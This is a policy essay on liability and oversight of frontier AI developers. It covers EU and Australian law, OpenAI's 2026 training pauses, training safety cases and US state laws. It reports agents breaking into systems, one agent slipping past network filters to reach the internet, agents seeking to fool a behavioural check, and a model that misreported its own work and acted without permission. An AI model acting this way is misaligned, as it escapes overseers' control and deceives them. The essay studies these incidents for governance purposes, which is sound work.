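Strict liability also depends on victims discovering who harmed them. If they trace only one accident in ten, the true expected payment falls from $5 million to $500,000, and even a developer that knew the full risk would save money by skipping the precaution. Services Australia never detected the agent, so under strict liability alone OpenAI might have paid nothing by staying silent. The damage was also small, so even full payment might have been trivial for OpenAI. The next agent to do the same thing could reach something more sensitive.

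Strict liability also gives a company a reason not to look for past accidents, because each one it finds could bring a claim. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. According to Information Age, it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. A legal duty to search and report would weaken the incentive not to look by making failure to report an offense in itself. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they currently decide whether to report incidents and would welcome a law requiring them to.

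### The EU's defense for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is an important test of how far strict liability can apply to AI. It entered into force in December 2024 and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability claims involving AI.

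The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm from that behavior.

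Courts can also order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence once the victim presents a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely, but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. These rules make audit reports and test records more useful to victims, but they also give company lawyers another reason to discourage employees from writing things down.

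Under what is often called the development risk defense, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is demanding because it refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not to what the company knew. The relevant period continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through software updates.

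In the worked example, the developer's sincere belief in the 0.1% figure would not protect it if the best available tests could have revealed the danger. If no existing test could have, the defense might succeed and the victims would go uncompensated. The directive partly restores the excuse of ignorance for behavior nobody could foresee. Much would again depend on how the failure is described. A developer could argue that the particular failure was undiscoverable, and a victim could reply that everyone knew such models sometimes break rules to finish a task. Member states may remove the defense under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it for all products under the old directive.

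The Medicare break-in would probably fall outside a law like this. OpenAI was still testing the model internally and had not put it on the market. The directive also compensates only individuals, for injuries, property damage and loss of private data, and Services Australia is a government agency. A liability law for products on sale does little about harm from a developer's own tests, and the agents did their damage during such tests in both the Australian and Hugging Face cases.

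### Australia's proposed duties

On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, and it plans a 2027 law that would create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society asked where the qualified people would come from, which is a fair question because meat inspectors and offshore regulators have had trouble with expertise.

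Mandatory reporting would cover OpenAI's disclosure of the incident, which required no new science, since an email takes minutes to write. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a blog that tracks AI incidents, also describes a recommendation that the government explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses quickly. Such protections would weaken developers' incentive to hide incidents they find when searching their records. If the protections were too generous, though, a company could escape responsibility for avoidable harm by reporting it.

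The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies responsible for developing a model that did harm, if they had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would no longer need to prove that the model or an individual employee intended the harm, which deals with Hattie's difficulty. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024, with a defense for companies that had adequate procedures.

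Foresight would still matter, because which steps are reasonable depends on the dangers a company could have known about. Internal audits and impact assessments would probably become the main evidence on both sides. A developer could use them to show that it had looked for the danger, and a prosecutor could use them to show that the developer had ignored what it found.

These are still proposals. The review asked the government only to consider the criminal offense, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not broken any law. Head Topics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

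The defense's first premise, that organizations can answer for what algorithms do, holds up reasonably well in this case. OpenAI had to explain itself to a parliament although nobody had proved that it foresaw the break-in, and a law could also require payment and impose penalties without that proof. Whether this prevents another break-in depends on what the company changes beforehand. At the October hearing, Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another hack by its agents the week before. That was much faster than the earlier 83 days, but the monitoring had not stopped the agents from getting in.

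## Training pauses and a shelved release: developers' decisions in 2026

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models, released one model with its strongest hacking features held back, and dropped its plan to release another. Each decision was a point where oversight could be applied, so if governing developers works for frontier AI, it should work in these cases.

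### What OpenAI decided, and on what evidence

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 (announced) | Pause some training for two weeks and delay the largest planned run | The Hugging Face intrusion, and tests of a new model's hacking ability |
| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking features limited to a few testers | Further tests of the same ability |
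| After September 20 | Pause all training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training |
| September 28 (reported) | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests that showed more deception and overstepping than in GPT-6 Astra |
| October 1 | Resume training | AI agents' attempts to break out of the repaired research systems |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. OpenAI believes its agents learned to cheat this way, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has also pointed to its reinforcement learning tasks as a source of the problem.

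On August 7, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Critical is a level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. At the level below, High, OpenAI may not release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

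OpenAI announced eleven days later that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* names the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra as the triggers. Smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. Unlike a Canadian department filling in its impact questionnaire, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution and acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level.

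OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable it had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if it has adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are adequate.

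### The agent that asked a chatbot for help

The September pause began with a search exercise. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network's filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. It tested the connection with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen of these contained clues from the exercise, and four asked how to get wider internet access.

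OpenAI called this incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair, since the agent did not break into anyone's systems. The company took it seriously because it was the first such incident since the repairs that followed the Hugging Face intrusion.

Those repairs included monitoring tools. Fortune wrote in early September that the tools would alert staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause a run if nobody resolved the alert in that time. On September 20 the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

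The company also abandoned the model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". OpenAI had attributed the July attack partly to training that rewarded cheating, and this case complicates that explanation. If rewards were the whole problem, correcting them should have been enough. Perhaps the penalty needed more time to work, or earlier training had already established the habit. Either way, a reviewer who checked only whether the scoring was correct would have approved this run.

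### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but pulled it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why. The new model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

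OpenAI withheld the model from the public after it did badly in tests, a good example of a release decision that prevented a foreseeable harm. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as fairly normal, because users would not have liked the model. It misreported its own work, which made it a poor product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons not to release it. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

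OpenAI also compared the model with its predecessor, which is easier than deciding how much deception is acceptable. Such a comparison catches a sudden decline, but it would miss a fault that both models shared and might miss one that grew slightly with every release. OpenAI stopped this release but did not end development of the underlying model, which it hopes to put through more reinforcement learning and use as the basis for later products.

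### Restarting on October 1

Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which is consistent with counting from the incident on September 20.

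OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is narrow, since it does not rule out routes that take more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on October 22.

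Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the research systems were safer on October 1 than on September 20, but little evidence about whether they were safe enough. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened.

### Who makes these decisions

OpenAI's posts mostly attribute the decisions to "we", but its Preparedness Framework is more specific. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. In 2024, OpenAI made this committee independent of management, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release.

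Who handles a problem on an ordinary day may matter more than the formal structure. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

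That account comes from employees who spoke anonymously, although the newspaper saw the messages. A spokesman said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. If the report is right, the executives had received a specific warning and could realistically have delayed the tests until monitoring improved. Better monitoring might not have prevented every intrusion, but OpenAI estimated that it would have given warning of the July attack.

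### Safety cases for training

On September 28 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those British offshore operators must submit. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody has studied.

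The idea appeared before the proposal, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and counted training as development. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Arguing that a system is safe to train is quite different, because the developer can't yet test a finished model as it can before deployment, and has to argue about one that doesn't exist and will keep changing until the training run ends.

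Under the guidelines, a run's safety case covers how the training tasks and scoring discourage bad behavior, and how the developer confines and monitors the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says the guidelines call for review by several senior managers, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Staff would also record their disagreements beforehand, in a "pre-mortem" that considers how the run might go wrong.

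These vetoes improve on the 2020 audit framework, whose auditors could only advise. They are weaker than the offshore rules because everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. Making managers answer for the safety case in performance reviews could help or hurt, since a manager who would lose a bonus over a serious incident has a reason to prevent one, but also a reason to argue that an incident was not serious.

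OpenAI was already using some form of safety case when the agent reached the chatbot on September 20. By the company's account, its argument rested on two assumptions: that agents in training had no way onto the live internet, and that the monitors would notice if one got there anyway. The first assumption was false. The second held up better, since an alert did reach a human reviewer, but nobody had made sure that the alert would reliably stop the run. Although the safety case did not prevent the incident, it showed OpenAI which assumption had failed and therefore which other runs were in danger, which is a fairly strong argument for writing such assumptions down.

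The blogger thezvi called the guidelines a good list but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the method of enumerating risks, which is also a weakness of failure modes and effects analysis. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, and would count an attempted breach as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. That last suggestion seems useful and easy to adopt, because a developer can learn as much about the model's tendencies from a blocked attempt as from a successful one, without the damage.

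The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its public release.

Recorded dissent also depends on staff feeling safe to disagree. Within about a week of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to the board and the two safety bodies, they asked the company to ensure its models can still be monitored and to protect open discussion of risks. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues drafting a pre-mortem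 the following month would probably have had the dismissals in mind.

### A review before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, extended the idea to the rest of a model's life. There are three stages:

1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments without live internet access.
2. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work.
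3. In external deployment, customers get it.

A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Early on, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how the model tends to behave. Later it relies more on the model's good behavior, because an assistant that can't access anything is of little use to employees.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, which leaves open whether a given review goes beyond the team that conducts it. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations assess some of its models and safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company describing this work as complementing its safety cases.

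Internal use, the stage between training and release, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Employees can connect an internal model to the internet, company messages and code, so it has many of the same opportunities to do harm as a released one. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, covers the company's released models but only some risks from the models it uses internally. The November reviews fill part of that gap, but they are only company policy.

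OpenAI says it has also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control would have saved little time in September, because most of the delay came from a failed automatic stop and from people unsure whether to intervene.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Earlier company policies, among the best known of which was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were meant to settle in advance when to pause training or withhold a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared included conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

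Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

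The argument is reasonable for a single company but works less well when several adopt it. Suppose two developers are level, and each has promised to pause a dangerous project only if it has a significant lead. Neither has to pause, even if both would prefer to stop together. If one gets six months ahead, its promise applies, but only until it decides that the lead is no longer significant. The promise therefore offers little protection in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

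OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since 2025. The Decoder reported that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Any change must meet conditions, including that it not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but one developer's recklessness could still lead another to loosen its rules.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argues that the top three developers have all abandoned or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, with no outside rule to prevent it. OpenAI's global affairs chief partly agrees. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national ones. In August, OpenAI was rewriting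 its Preparedness Framework while using the old version to decide what to do about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Since then, competition has not always kept developers from pausing work. On August 14 Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. OpenAI stopped twice without waiting for its rivals. Both companies paused some work after serious incidents, which seem to have influenced their decisions more than their written policies did.

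OpenAI's pauses were also short, lasting about 25 days in total, less than the planned gap between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. A danger that took a year to understand would be a much harder test for the company. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a later post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI proposed capability thresholds at which every developer would stop until it could show adequate safeguards, but left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

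Outsiders already have some influence over releases. In June, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants fixed standards so that the outcome doesn't depend on political whims. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by third parties, though some commentators doubted that the First Amendment would allow this. It is therefore possible to make a developer hold back a product, but it would be much harder to make one stop an internal training run that the government doesn't know about.

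### Decisions that depend on measuring the model

Every decision in the table rested on evidence about system behavior. Test results led OpenAI to limit Astra's hacking features because of the model's capabilities, and to shelve its successor because of that model's tendencies. Without those results, even a careful executive would have had little reason to stop. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to govern the developer instead of the model, because a developer can't fulfill a duty to decide well without evidence on which to base its decisions.

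Regulators who set limits on AI behavior still have reason to oversee developers' conduct. The July attack was evidence about behavior, and OpenAI had received milder warnings since May. Tests produce results only if someone pays for them, and the results matter only if someone with authority reads them and is willing to miss a launch date.

A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test is harder to catch. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception was found because it happened while OpenAI was checking. A model that was better at recognizing tests might have passed and gone on sale in October. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models notice that they are being tested and setting a level at which the developer must stop. They also tell developers not to let automated graders see a model's written reasoning, because a model that earns points for harmless-looking reasoning may learn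 to write it. Both precautions are sensible, but they protect the evidence only while the model's reasoning reveals what it is doing.

### Harm before anyone decides on release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal and the one that contacted the chatbot were all in training or internal tests. A rule that governs only releases would not have applied to any of these incidents.

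Placing controls at the start of training helps, but not completely. OpenAI approved the September run after a month of repairs, with a safety case, and the agent still got out. Its approvers had to predict what a model would do after training it had not yet received. The guidelines therefore call for safety documents before a developer *continues* a run, and for automatic pauses during it. A long run then involves a series of smaller decisions, some of which employees have to make at short notice with incomplete information. Decisions of this kind went wrong in June and in September. On-call staff let the hacking test continue after the first alert, and reviewers hesitated over the second.

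### How much of the work people still do

The case for accountability tools depends on people being able to keep examining a developer's decisions, however capable its models become. Anthropic's own figures give some reason to doubt that they can. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February.

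The figure for code is little evidence of who makes the decisions, since an engineer can choose what to build and let Claude write it. The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant, but it is less certain because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic counts this as work under human supervision and does not claim that Claude is fully autonomous. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Lehane writes that its agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that AI systems are not independently producing their own successors.

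A handful of people still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, and they can record their reasons. A company makes few such decisions in a year, and the number need not rise as models become more capable. But much of what went wrong in July began with smaller choices, such as which tasks to train on and how to score them. Developers face vast numbers of these choices and have begun to give them to AI systems. OpenAI's guidelines suggest using agents, along with manual checks, to clean up training data.

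The evidence that decision-makers receive increasingly comes from models too. People at OpenAI decided to restart training on October 1, but AI agents had done the search for escape routes. Using agents was probably right, since they found flaws that people had missed. But the quality of the decision depended on how thoroughly the agents searched and how honestly they reported their findings, which a manager can't check by reading the meeting minutes. In a post described in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI does more of it. To examine the October decision properly, an auditor would have to repeat some of the agents' search, using different models or people with enough time.

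## Rules for the company as a whole: the entity-based proposal, US state laws and embedded assessors

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training in 2026 and when it had done enough to resume. Legislators who want a say in such decisions must first define whom their law covers. A definition based on released models would have left out most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model they ran on. In July 2025, about a year before that attack, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, whatever models they are building.

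The entity-based proposal responds to the dangers that concern AI safety researchers, such as models that deceive their developers or help someone make a biological weapon. It leaves aside software that processes insurance claims or recognizes faces, although such systems gave AI ethics researchers many of their reasons for regulating organizations. The two groups therefore recommend a similar target for regulation despite having different worries. This agreement modestly supports the idea, because the case from frontier risk would be unaffected if ethics researchers were wrong about past disasters.

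### Why a limit on computing power goes out of date

Every regulation needs a trigger, the condition that determines whom it covers. The best-known American attempt to set one for frontier AI was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. An amendment added the condition that the computing cost at least $100 million.

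No research had shown that models above this threshold were especially dangerous. Supporters used it as a rough stand-in for the generation after GPT-4, and it soon looked out of date. In the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Reasoning models also do better with more time to think, so their abilities depend partly on computing done after training, which the threshold did not count.

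The limit is also hard to apply. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial text for it to learn from. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model only if generating the text counts as training. Similar questions arise when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or when a model keeps learning after release. Legislators can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and a developer near the limit will prefer the answer that exempts its model.

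As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold eventually covers many ordinary models. A regulator could keep raising it, but would need the expertise to know when.

A legislature could instead regulate companies whose models show a dangerous behavior, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers an incentive not to test for deception, since finding it would bring them under regulation. The negligence rule in the Medicare example had the same flaw, because it excused a developer that chose not to investigate.

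They are just as critical of rules aimed at particular uses of AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required businesses to write an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected someone's access to jobs or services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They concede that a court might reject this reading as absurd.

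Their other point about users is stronger. A business that buys an AI system usually cannot find out whether the model learned during training to deceive people. Canadian departments and New York employers had a similar problem with the software they bought.

### Risks that no single model carries

Some frontier risks have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer whose models pass every test might still guard a new and much better training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

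Combining models causes another problem. Suppose a company has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. A reviewer might reasonably approve each one, but the agent could get that knowledge from the weaker model. A company could also run hundreds of small models together, each well below any computing limit.

The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, resembled this last case. Testing one copy of the research model would have revealed nothing about the message board or the shared server. But the model's training had also made it more likely to look for forbidden routes, so an inspector who examined only OpenAI's procedures would have missed part of the danger. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the rules for a covered company could include tests of its models.

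The entity-based proposal compares AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial institutions according to features such as their size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, applies mainly to individual drugs, which take a long time to develop and which the manufacturer usually can't make more dangerous after they leave the factory. A widely used AI system is closer to a bank account, since its developer can alter it after release and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

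This is a good argument for supervision that continues after a product's launch, but it gives less reason to expect that the supervision will work. Large regulated banks failed in 2008 even though examiners could check how much capital they held to absorb losses, and an examiner at an AI company has no comparable figure to check.

Regulating the company as a whole also avoids a problem with requiring a report on every new model, which is deciding when a retrained or combined model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs. It might also have to report major decisions between those dates. Such a duty would have covered OpenAI's research model from its first day of training.

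### A trigger of one billion dollars

The entity-based proposal's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The proposal estimated that five to ten American companies were producing frontier systems, and predicted that their budgets would change more slowly than their models. Legislators also find a budget easier to understand than a count of arithmetic operations.

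A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law. An attempt to split up a developer would probably be obvious because so few are near the frontier.

Small firms with dangerous models are a more serious problem. If it becomes cheap to build a model that can help design a biological weapon, a company that spends $50 million a year might have one, and the law would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves and answer that the most advanced developers would still create distinctive risks, so a law covering them would remain necessary even if it was no longer sufficient. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. They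 doubt that strict limits on who may possess a model would work without close international cooperation, and they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

That reply is reasonable, but a spending limit could go out of date for much the same reason as a computing limit. Computing is a large part of what frontier research costs. If AI systems take over more of the research and make it cheaper, a company might stay near the frontier on a smaller budget. So far the largest developers seem to have spent what they saved on more research, so the problem may take a while to appear.

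Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise, in which a law could cover companies based on the models they train and then regulate all their risky activities. A developer that had trained one sufficiently large model would, for instance, also have to protect its research secrets. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, and the states have adopted a version of it.

### Three state laws

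California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The California and New York laws closely resemble each other:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the full duties | The developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million | The same two conditions |
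| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

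A developer has the full duties only if its model exceeds the computing limit and the company exceeds the revenue limit. In California, a developer that exceeds only the computing limit has lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a test based on research spending rather than revenue, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would meet their test but escape the full state duties.

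California's law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the limit by moving work to the later stages. It doesn't count the extra computing used when a model generates longer reasoning before answering.

The duties cover more than the models. California requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) and how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. Employees who report certain dangers have legal protection. The text covers the theft of training methods less clearly than the theft of weights.

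Under California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare break-in, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report either. This would be harder to argue for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check on their behavior.

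The penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI was reportedly spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for past incidents, so California's maximum fine for one violation would have paid for less than two days of the search. A state can put more pressure on a developer through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

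### Following a plan that may be inadequate

ARI, the advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, considers the state laws necessary first steps. The laws hold a developer to the framework it writes, but ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that they do not guarantee that a published framework meets any standard of adequacy.

Suppose one company promises to test each model for hacking ability once, shortly before release, while another promises to repeat the test every month during training and to stop the run if its monitors fail. Both can obey the law, but the second company can break its promises in many more ways, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less. California requires a framework to address a list of topics, and a developer that changes its framework substantially must publish the new version with a justification, but neither rule prevents a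 company from weakening its plan.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by prohibiting a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this vague limit on what a model might do.

Defenders of the state approach can reply that publication has some value in itself. Anyone can read a Californian framework and compare it with a competitor's, whereas the Massachusetts pollution plans stayed private. However, a reader who finds a framework weak can only complain about it. It is also unclear what else a legislature could have written in 2025, when researchers still disagreed about how to measure the main dangers.

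ARI wants a federal regulator to check both whether a developer follows its framework (compliance assurance) and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards (adequacy assurance). Private verifiers could eventually take over some of the compliance work, but the government would never delegate the judgment about adequacy.

The proposal covers developers that have started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five kinds of danger, including hacking, the automation of AI research, and loss of control. For each one, a developer would explain why its tests are good enough and state which test result would require it to act. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed schedule, drawing on what developers already do and on independent research. It could change the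 technical requirements but could not lower the margin of safety.

To check all this, the government would test the models and also keep a team of examiners reviewing each developer's practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. ARI gives a good reason for having both. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while examiners can discover that the developer never ran the tests. If the government regulated only behavior, it would depend on tests that someone might skip. Regulators who looked only at conduct might find the developer's paperwork in order and still know little about the model.

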